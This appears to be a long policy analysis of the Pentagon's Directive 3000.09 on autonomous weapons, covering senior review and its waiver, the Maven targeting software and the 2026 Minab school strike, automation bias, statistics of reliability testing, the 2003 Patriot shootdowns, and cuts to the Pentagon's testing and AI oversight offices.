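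The services cannot avoid review altogether by calling a weapon a prototype, because the definition of fielding expressly includes prototyping projects. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, or making it available for such use, "regardless of the acquisition approach". Tests, exercises and experiments do not count. Fifty autonomous drones would need no approval to fly on a test range in Nevada. If the Pentagon gave the same drones to a unit in the Pacific to use in a war, it would be fielding them, even if it still called them prototypes.

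A trial in a war zone would be harder to classify, because the same flight could be both an experiment and an attack. The more natural reading is that an attack on a real enemy is operational use, even if the military also hopes to learn from it.

The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field, so a weapon that a company has developed with its own money may need approval only before fielding. Officials would then first see the weapon after its main design choices were fixed.

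### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, so a field commander or a company would have to persuade one of them to do so. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

One official can request a waiver without the others' agreement. If the Under Secretary for Policy opposed a weapon, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering could ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirement for Policy's approval. A waiver can therefore resolve a disagreement as well as save time, provided that the deputy secretary accepts that the need is urgent.

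A waiver suspends the requirement for the two approvals and their accompanying checks. The rest of the directive still applies, including the requirements for appropriate human judgement, realistic testing, legal review and operator training, and the rules for commanders.

A waiver would mainly remove independent verification. The service that wanted the weapon would still have to test it, but three senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough. In a real emergency, the pressure that justified the waiver might also lead the service to shorten the tests.

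Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. A waiver could save lives if an enemy introduced a weapon that US forces could counter only with an autonomous system, because they would not have to wait for two reviews. A time limit on waivers would answer part of the criticism, because the military could act immediately and complete the reviews later. Congress now receives an explanation and an expected duration within 30 days of each waiver, under the provision reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but waivers do not require its consent.

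### What is known of the reviews

The only clear public figure for how many weapons have had to go through senior review is more than seven years old. In March 2019, when the first directive had been in force for over six years, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, which Human Rights Watch cites, also found that no weapon was known to have gone through the process.

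Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. The first seems more likely, since the most advanced projects were still experimental and most existing weapons were semi-autonomous or defensive. But the statement does not rule out waivers.

The Pentagon became less open after it reissued the directive in 2023, repeatedly refusing to discuss particular weapons (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). That August, an unnamed senior defence official told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but added that the details were "not unclassified". The official may have meant that at least one weapon had entered review, or only that the department was putting the new procedure into practice. In November, a spokeswoman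 would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, 2023).

There is no public count of how many weapons the officials have reviewed, approved or refused since March 2019, or of how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted in that time. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the review is strict, because the public record would look the same whether the officials had rejected several dangerous designs, approved everything or never met. The refusal to comment is therefore not evidence that the United States has approved such a weapon.

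The Pentagon could release the number of reviews it conducts each year without naming any weapon or describing what it can do. But a low number would be hard to interpret, because the services might be proposing few autonomous weapons or classifying most of those they propose as exempt.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years. It was the first large programme to test how the review would work on a tight schedule. DefenseScoop reported that Hicks said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so being in the programme did not determine whether a drone needed senior review.

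The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, consulted the department's policy staff on how to apply the directive to Replicator, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024). The Pentagon has not disclosed whether any Replicator weapon went through senior review or received a waiver.

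Possibly none of the programme's weapons needed either approval. One of the first was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. According to Just Security, earlier versions could pursue a selected target by themselves after losing contact, but human operators largely piloted them until the final dive. A weapon used this way is semi-autonomous, so the military could buy thousands of them without senior review.

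The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025. CSIS reports that its budget began at $225 million and that the fiscal 2027 request was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June 2026, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update of the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. He asked whether the group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm during weapons development, testing and fielding.

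Hegseth has since reorganised the work twice. By early July he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also called for talks with Congress by the end of 2026 about giving the command its own powers to acquire weapons.

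No public statement has described how the command would handle senior reviews. The directive would still apply, since it binds every part of the Pentagon, but the new command is not among the bodies that must submit weapons for approval. If the command began to develop or buy weapons itself, the Pentagon would need to add it to those bodies or make an existing one responsible for its submissions.

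## Software that recommends targets to a person

The best-known military use of AI in the 2026 war with Iran was the Maven Smart System, software that helps staff find targets, rank them and plan strikes. The Pentagon can adopt and change such software without the senior review it requires for autonomous weapons, even if most of the targets on a commander's list come from the software.

### Why the review does not apply

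Suppose software recommends a building as a target and an officer approves a missile strike on it. Because a person selected the target, the missile is semi-autonomous at most and normally exempt from review by the three senior officials. They don't review the software either, because it doesn't fire anything and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems. This is true even if the officer only glanced at the recommendation.

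In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, calls the use of AI in target development the chief gap in the directive. DiNapoli gives the example of three systems from a 2020 military technology demonstration. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons. Together they handled much of the process between detecting a target and firing at it. But Michael Meier, an Army adviser on the law of war, has pointed out that none of them is a weapon system, so the directive doesn't cover them.

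Military lawyers conduct formal legal reviews of new weapons, but much of the AI used to develop targets also falls outside these reviews. The United States does not accept that international law obliges it to review new "means and methods" of warfare, a broader category that might include targeting software. Meier has asked whether it should extend legal reviews to such software anyway.

Even when a target-recommending system is not part of a weapon, commanders must follow the law of war in every attack, and President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to test AI for national security. DiNapoli's conclusion that such a system has no "public-facing governance" is therefore slightly too strong. But neither rule gives officials outside the project a veto before the software goes into use.

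Lawyers and officers disagree about whether AI should recommend targets. Brad Boyd, whom DiNapoli cites, thinks recommending targets is one of the things AI "just shouldn't do". John Tramazzo replies that the practice is not inherently illegal or immoral. DiNapoli wants the military to use AI to recommend targets, under a clear standard of human control.

### What Maven takes in and what it leaves to people

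The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video automatically. The current Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir, also lets staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. CSIS reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a programme of record in March 2026, a status that normally gives a system a lasting place in the budget.

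US military doctrine divides targeting into six steps. The table shows what public accounts reveal about Maven's part in each.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | No role described publicly | The commander sets the aims and limits |
| Target development | Combines images, video and other intelligence; detects objects; identifies priority targets | Analysts judge what each target is and whether it is lawful |
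| Capabilities analysis | Helps to choose weapons | Planners accept or change the choice |
| Commander's decision | Speeds up the planning | The commander approves or rejects the strike |
| Force execution | No role described publicly | Crews carry out the attack |
| Combat assessment | No role described publicly | Staff judge the damage and whether to strike again |

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials described Maven's role in identifying top-priority targets and choosing weapons. Maven also reportedly uses Claude, a language model from Anthropic. According to a New York Times story that Futurism summarises, Claude helps "identify points of interest for military intelligence officers". None of these accounts explains how Maven ranks targets, how often it is wrong, or how much of the underlying evidence an officer sees before approving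 a target.

In an earlier case, a person made the wrong decision after the software detected something real. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm.

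The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly found a vehicle, but the commander was wrong about the people in it. The commander selected the target, so the attack would not have counted as autonomous.

### A thousand targets in a day

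The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Claude, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The targets suggested and the targets struck may not have been the same, since commanders can reject suggestions and add targets from elsewhere.

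A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person reviewing 1,000 targets in sequence would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes each. The result changes greatly with the number of reviewers and the amount of work done beforehand:

| Reviewers working in parallel | Targets left to review | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
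| 100 | 1,000 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 10 | 100, after earlier vetting of 900 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These figures are based on reviewers working 24 hours without a break, targets arriving evenly, and one person checking each target once. If every target needed two people, the time for each check would halve. They also combine the campaign's targets into a single queue, although Israel and the United States may have reviewed their targets separately.

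The assumption about earlier vetting matters most. Military doctrine distinguishes deliberate targets, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targets, which come up during operations. The opening strikes of a planned campaign probably hit mostly deliberate targets, so staff may have spent hours on some of them long before the war. The arithmetic therefore does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target in Iran.

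Checking targets carefully would take many people. If an analyst needed two hours to compare new satellite images of a site with old ones, checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 analysts working non-stop for 24 hours. Software that reduces strike planning to minutes does not reduce this work unless it can also do the comparison reliably.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow, though he gave no figure. Israel's experience in Gaza shows how AI can create this time pressure. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, the Israeli military often ran out of good targets in earlier conflicts, but AI helped it assemble new ones faster than it could attack them. When targets are plentiful, a commander who wants to strike more of them has a reason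 to hurry the people who check them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a republished CNN story.

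The school site was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground there years before the attack. Just Security notes that the same block still contained buildings that the Guard Corps navy used, which were lawful targets. A strike on the block was therefore not unlawful in itself, so the question is why US forces hit the school.

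There is strong evidence that they did. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting confirmed the initial finding to the Washington Post, whose story The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. But the Trump administration had still not directly accepted blame in July, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

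Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times identified two central failures: staff missed an analyst's note about changes at the site, and military databases did not exchange information. According to Chennamkulath, Bloomberg reported in September that the investigation had also found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

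These accounts agree that the intelligence was outdated, but they do not establish that AI chose the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that, according to the New York Times, the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. Sources told Semafor that people were to blame, not AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

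Palantir has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion does not contradict the Bloomberg report. If Maven accurately displayed a record that was years out of date, the software worked as designed. Staff could still have relied on it too heavily, for instance by assuming that somebody had checked the site recently because it was in the system. Earlier vetting would then have made matters worse by making an old mistake look like an established fact.

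As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published the findings that could settle this. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April. Egypt Independent reported in July that an official told CNN the command then needed to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. But CNN's other sources said leaders had held off ordering a standard review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

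Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Maven recommended or ranked the school, how long anyone reviewed it, or whether anyone requested a comparison of old and new images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Commanders have that duty whether or not they use AI, so this argument does not depend on Maven's role.

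### Whether people check what the software recommends

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer thinks the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. An attack is semi-autonomous if a person makes the decision, but that decision protects civilians only if the person is willing and able to reject the machine's recommendation. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people are often unwilling or unable to do so.

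Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice or to overlook a problem that the machine has not flagged. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students on a simulated flying task. Students with an automated monitoring aid missed about 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events. On the facts reported so far, Minab looks more like a failure to notice an unflagged problem, because the main database contained no warning about the school.

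*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested whether people would follow random advice from a robot. Several hundred students and online volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which. After each answer, the robot gave its randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, no better than guessing.

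Training may help, though a little knowledge may not be enough. In an experiment Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft, some with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly reluctant to follow its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

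None of the three experiments tested serving targeting staff, so the percentages cannot be used to predict how often an officer would wrongly approve a target. Professional analysts know more about the subject and can consult colleagues, but they may also be tired, under orders to move quickly, and used to a system that is usually right. Military training may not remove the problem. DiNapoli cites an argument that automation bias in Patriot air-defence units effectively transferred control from the operators to the machine.

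Even if an investigation attributed Minab to "human error", the software's designers could still share responsibility. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew, but civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. Targeting software could also make mistakes more likely if it displayed a five-year-old record in the same way as one from yesterday.

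DiNapoli proposes that human control is meaningful if a person can understand a system's results and shape them. An officer who could reject a target but not find out the age of the evidence for it would have little understanding on which to base a decision. This test is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, but it does not specify how much the officer must understand.

Better software could make some of these checks easier. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody reviews the results after a strike. Without that review, the military cannot know whether AI has made its attacks more accurate.

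The evidence from Maven's early years is limited. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after the US military introduced AI, and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, which could have increased the harm by itself.

### The proposal to call the software a weapon

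The CSIS proposal would bring targeting software under Directive 3000.09 by counting it as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated.

CSIS bases its case on the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can need three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, so a military that wants to use thousands of drones together has a strong reason to give their work to software. In one of CSIS's examples, an Army surveillance drone finds a target and a Navy loitering munition, which is closer, attacks it. A review of the munition alone would miss any software that matched it to the target and ordered the attack.

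The new definition would have less effect on Maven. Maven would still not count as an autonomous weapon as long as an officer approves every target, because it would not be engaging targets without human intervention. CSIS describes Maven as an intelligence and targeting tool that cannot yet direct thousands of drones in real time. The definition is better suited to software that might follow Maven.

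But CSIS also argues that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include Maven, because its recommendations lead to strikes. The Pentagon would have to choose between this scope and the narrower definition, and only the broader one would bring software like that used in Iran under senior review.

The broad scope would be hard to apply. A program that forecasts the weather over a target or translates an intercepted phone call can also contribute to a killing. Three senior officials could not examine every such program twice, and they might approve most without much thought. Software also changes far more often than missiles do. If a major update needed two new approvals, even a correction that protected civilians could be delayed.

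One reason to keep recommendation software separate from autonomous weapons is that an officer can reject a bad recommendation but might have no chance to stop an autonomous attack. If both counted as autonomous weapons, the yearly report to Congress on such weapons would mix systems that need human approval for each strike with systems that do not, making it harder for lawmakers to see whether the military had stopped requiring that approval.

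Just Security agrees with much of CSIS's account of the problem, noting that AI in the Iran war already advised on steps before and after a weapon was fired. But it would only tighten the directive's existing definitions, and this smaller change could leave recommendation software outside the review.

CSIS wants US forces to start experimenting with autonomy now, because Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It does not intend its definition to slow the Pentagon down. Senior review would be one way to make the software more reliable as the military gives it more authority.

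A separate rule for decision-support software would address the reported failures at Minab more directly. It could require the software to show the date and source of the evidence for each target, and to warn the officer when newer images conflict with that evidence. It could also require a human to compare recent images before any strike on a site with an old record. The Pentagon could apply these requirements without classifying the software as a weapon. They would work only if the analysts' corrections reached the system, and the note about the school reportedly did not.

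## How human judgement is tested and verified

Showing that people exercise judgement over a weapon requires separate evidence that the weapon behaves as its designers intended, that its operator can understand and stop it, and that somebody used that ability in a given strike. The Department of Defense has rules for testing the weapon and its controls, but has published no way to measure whether a person exercised judgement in a particular attack.

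| Question | What Directive 3000.09 requires | What the evidence can show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the weapon behave as intended? | Verification and validation, realistic trials, monitoring and retesting after fielding | How often the weapon failed in the conditions that testers tried |
| Can its operator understand and stop it? | Clear controls and status displays, operators whom the services certify as trained | Whether trained people managed the weapon during trials |
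| Did a person exercise judgement in this strike? | "Appropriate care" from everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | No published measure |

### What the tests involve

Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that the result suits its real purpose. Suppose a specification required a drone to turn back whenever it lost its radio link. A drone that did so would pass verification, but it would fail validation if constant enemy jamming kept it from ever reaching a target.

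The directive requires developmental and operational testing for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon buys it. In developmental testing, engineers examine a weapon under controlled conditions while it is still fairly cheap to change. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions close to those of war. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which nobody programmed and which may appear only when several drones, or parts of one drone, interact.

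Testing continues after the main operational trials. The directive deals with later changes partly through "operating states". A drone might have separate states for searching, tracking, waiting for approval, attacking and returning. A "state transition matrix" sets out which state can follow which. If an update let the drone go straight from tracking to attacking, the matrix would change, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order new trials of the whole weapon.

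This works well for catching changes in the human role, but less well for changes in what the drone recognises. If engineers retrained the software and it began to mistake more buses for army lorries, every state and transition would stay the same. The directive still requires "appropriate" tests of such an update, chiefly to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features.

The directive also makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. No such threshold appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon would accept one unintended attack in a hundred or one in a million. Demonstrating the lower rate would require far more testing.

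### How many clean trials are enough

If a loitering munition attacks the wrong object with probability *p* on each use, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can use this formula to find the largest *p* for which a run with no wrong attacks would not be surprising. They often count a result as surprising if its chance is below 5%.

Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the largest failure rate compatible with *n* tests without a failure, and statisticians call it the 95% upper bound.

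| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | About 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10 months |
| 30,000 | About 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | More than 8 years |

A run of 300 trials without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of roughly 1%. At that rate, a munition used 5,000 times would attack the wrong object about 50 times. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial used up a $50,000 munition, the trials would cost $1.5 billion. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

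A fairly unreliable weapon can appear reliable in a short series of tests. One that fails on average once in every 200 uses would still have about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes independent trials under the conditions of real use. Thirty drones that fly over the same range on the same afternoon share the light, the terrain and the targets, so they provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials. An overall figure can also hide a higher failure rate in some conditions. If only 15 of the 300 clean trials took place in fog, the failure rate in fog could be as high as about 18%.

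Simulation avoids the cost of live trials. A computer could run 30,000 simulated attacks overnight, and the directive calls for modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" when testers check updated software. But simulated attacks without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the programmers never included a bus with ladders on its roof, no number of runs will reveal that the munition mistakes such a bus for a rocket launcher. Testers still need live trials to learn how closely the simulation matches reality.

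The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed Pentagon test policy and recommended testing weapons repeatedly during development. It suggested using "digital twins", computer models that engineers keep matched to the real weapon, along with continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

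An adaptive enemy weakens the calculation further, because it does not choose situations at random. The munition might mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher once in 10,000 trials, because that lorry carries an unusual load of pipes. An enemy that discovered this could put pipes on hundreds of lorries to draw attacks away from its real launchers, and the failure rate for those lorries would be close to 100%. The directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", so testers can have a team play the enemy and search for such tricks. However, a month-long search that finds nothing gives limited assurance about an enemy that has a year to look.

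In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego raised the possibility that adversaries would deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded weapons, such as strikes on the wrong people, so that host countries would restrict US forces' access to their bases.

Software updates also reduce the value of past trials. Strictly speaking, 300 trials without a failure are evidence only about the software version tested. If the Army could run 300 trials a month and engineers changed the software every month, trials of the current version could never show a failure rate much below 1%. Testers can reuse older results if they can show that an update did not change the relevant behaviour. This is often possible for a small correction to ordinary code, but much harder for a retrained recognition model.

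The same calculation applies to ordinary missiles, but nobody fires 30,000 of them in trials. Engineers gain confidence by testing the fuse, motor and seeker separately and by learning how each can fail. No army requires its gunners to prove an error rate below 1 in 10,000 either. The calculation limits what officials can truthfully claim after a few hundred trials, but it is a poor argument for keeping every autonomous weapon out of service until it has flown 30,000 times.

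### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Adding a human supervisor seems to reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 300 error-free trials show that a weapon errs at most 1% of the time, and an operator catches all 60 staged errors in a test. By the same rule, the operator misses at most about 5% of errors. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined error rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Proving that rate for the weapon alone would take about 6,000 trials.

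Multiplying the failure probabilities of the weapon and the operator is valid only if the two fail independently. They did not during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, killed three allied aviators in two incidents. Operators were present in both.

On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen. According to the British military inquiry, the system had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the jet as friendly, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

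The inquiry found several causes besides the crew's decision. The system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. Training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace.

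On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and readied their launchers. The missile did not exist, but the system was in automatic mode and fired without a further command.

When the Tornado was shot down, a human was in the loop, since the crew decided to fire. When the Hornet was shot down, a human was on the loop, since the crew could have stopped the automatic launch but did not realise one was imminent. Both crews relied on the same faulty classification as the machine, so neither provided an independent check.

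In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two shootdowns would be a failure rate of one in a million. Even though people would still have died at that rate, testers would have needed about three million trials without an error to demonstrate it in advance.

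Nobody counts the errors that operators stopped, so the incidents do not show that supervision is useless, but they are evidence that testers should assess the weapon and its crew together. For example, testers could feed false tracks into the system, cut its link to the wider network and measure how often trained crews held their fire. The directive's requirement for demonstrations before fielding leaves room for such trials, but no published standard sets their number or difficulty.

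### Whether anyone exercised judgement

Trials can show that people are able to use a weapon carefully, but not that anyone did so on a particular day. The directive's definitions do not help much. The 2012 version defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, objected that this left unclear whether the operator had to move a cursor over the target's image or could just say "Go" if only one group of targets was in view. The Pentagon changed "determination" to "identification" in 2023, but this does not resolve the ambiguity.

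Investigators could record indirect signs of judgement, such as how long an officer spent on each target, which images the officer opened and how many recommendations the officer rejected. All of these are ambiguous. An officer who rejects 2% of recommendations may be careless or may have excellent software, and a long delay may reflect a slow computer.

Airports test screeners more directly, by inserting images of fictional weapons into luggage scans to check whether they are noticed. A targeting unit could do the same in exercises by adding false targets, such as a clinic with an out-of-date military label, and measure officers' vigilance by the share they catch. Planting false targets in live operations would be dangerous, however, and officers who expect traps in an exercise may be more careful than they are in a war. The method would also help more with automation bias than with moral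 questions, such as whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians.

Gubrud and Altmann's standard is much stricter. They wanted commanders to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. Operators would have to take an "unmistakable" action to start each attack, and a separate one to choose the target if there was any ambiguity. An inspector could check these actions fairly easily. The information rule would be harder to apply, because nearly all military sensors now process their data before anyone sees it. Taken literally, the rule might forbid operators to rely on an ordinary radar display.

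The Pentagon may already have ordered two officials to make human judgement testable. One of its AI principles calls for personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care". Since January 2023, the directive has instructed the under secretary for research and the chief AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing those principles. Neither official has published a result for weapons.

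### The cuts at the testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon's independent check on whether new weapons work. The armed services carry out most of the tests. The director's office sets standards, approves test plans for the largest programmes and others on its oversight list, and evaluates the results. Under the directive, the office also oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

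In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and gave it seven days to end contractor support, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year. In a memo quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*, he argued that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80%. The Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its latest request, according to the Arms Control Association.

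The office has regained some of the posts and had 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land warfare team fell from 19 posts to 4 and had only 5 by January, while the cyber team fell from 10 to 5 and recovered to 9. Defense News reports that the reorganisation also closed the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which would have been a natural place to develop ways to test autonomy.

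The number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of that drop is due to the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. GAO's findings are stronger evidence of the cuts' effects. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked expertise in some areas, including electronic warfare. That gap is especially serious for autonomous weapons, because jamming can both interfere with a weapon and cut its link to the person supervising it.

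Fast-track programmes are another weak point. The Pentagon's "middle tier" route skips some of the usual steps to deliver weapons sooner. In February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 active programmes on this route were on the oversight list. Some of the office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid the operational testing that the law requires. The directive's testing rules apply to every route, but if a programme is not on the list, the service that wants the weapon largely judges its own work.

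Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument has some merit, because a force that waits years for a drone may lose people it could have saved. It is weaker for the risk of unintended attacks, which falls on troops and civilians after the Pentagon has accepted the weapon. GAO did not identify any fielded weapon with a defect that the cuts had allowed through, but with fewer people looking for defects, the absence of known ones is less reassuring than it was.

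### The audit of the AI office

The directive assigns a second office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, to give guidance on testing AI in weapons. It also requires weapons with AI to follow the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026, found that the office had staffing and coordination problems. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. By February 2026, the office's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

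The audit is also relevant to the lack of a measure of human judgement. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) notes that the office counted completed tasks but had no metrics for whether the military was putting the principles into practice. The office could therefore complete all 64 tasks without knowing whether officers were exercising judgement.

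GAO surveyed ten parts of the military about one use of AI each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). An Air Force respondent complained of having too little information about the data or algorithms in companies' proprietary models. That would be a serious problem for a weapon, because the directive requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain.

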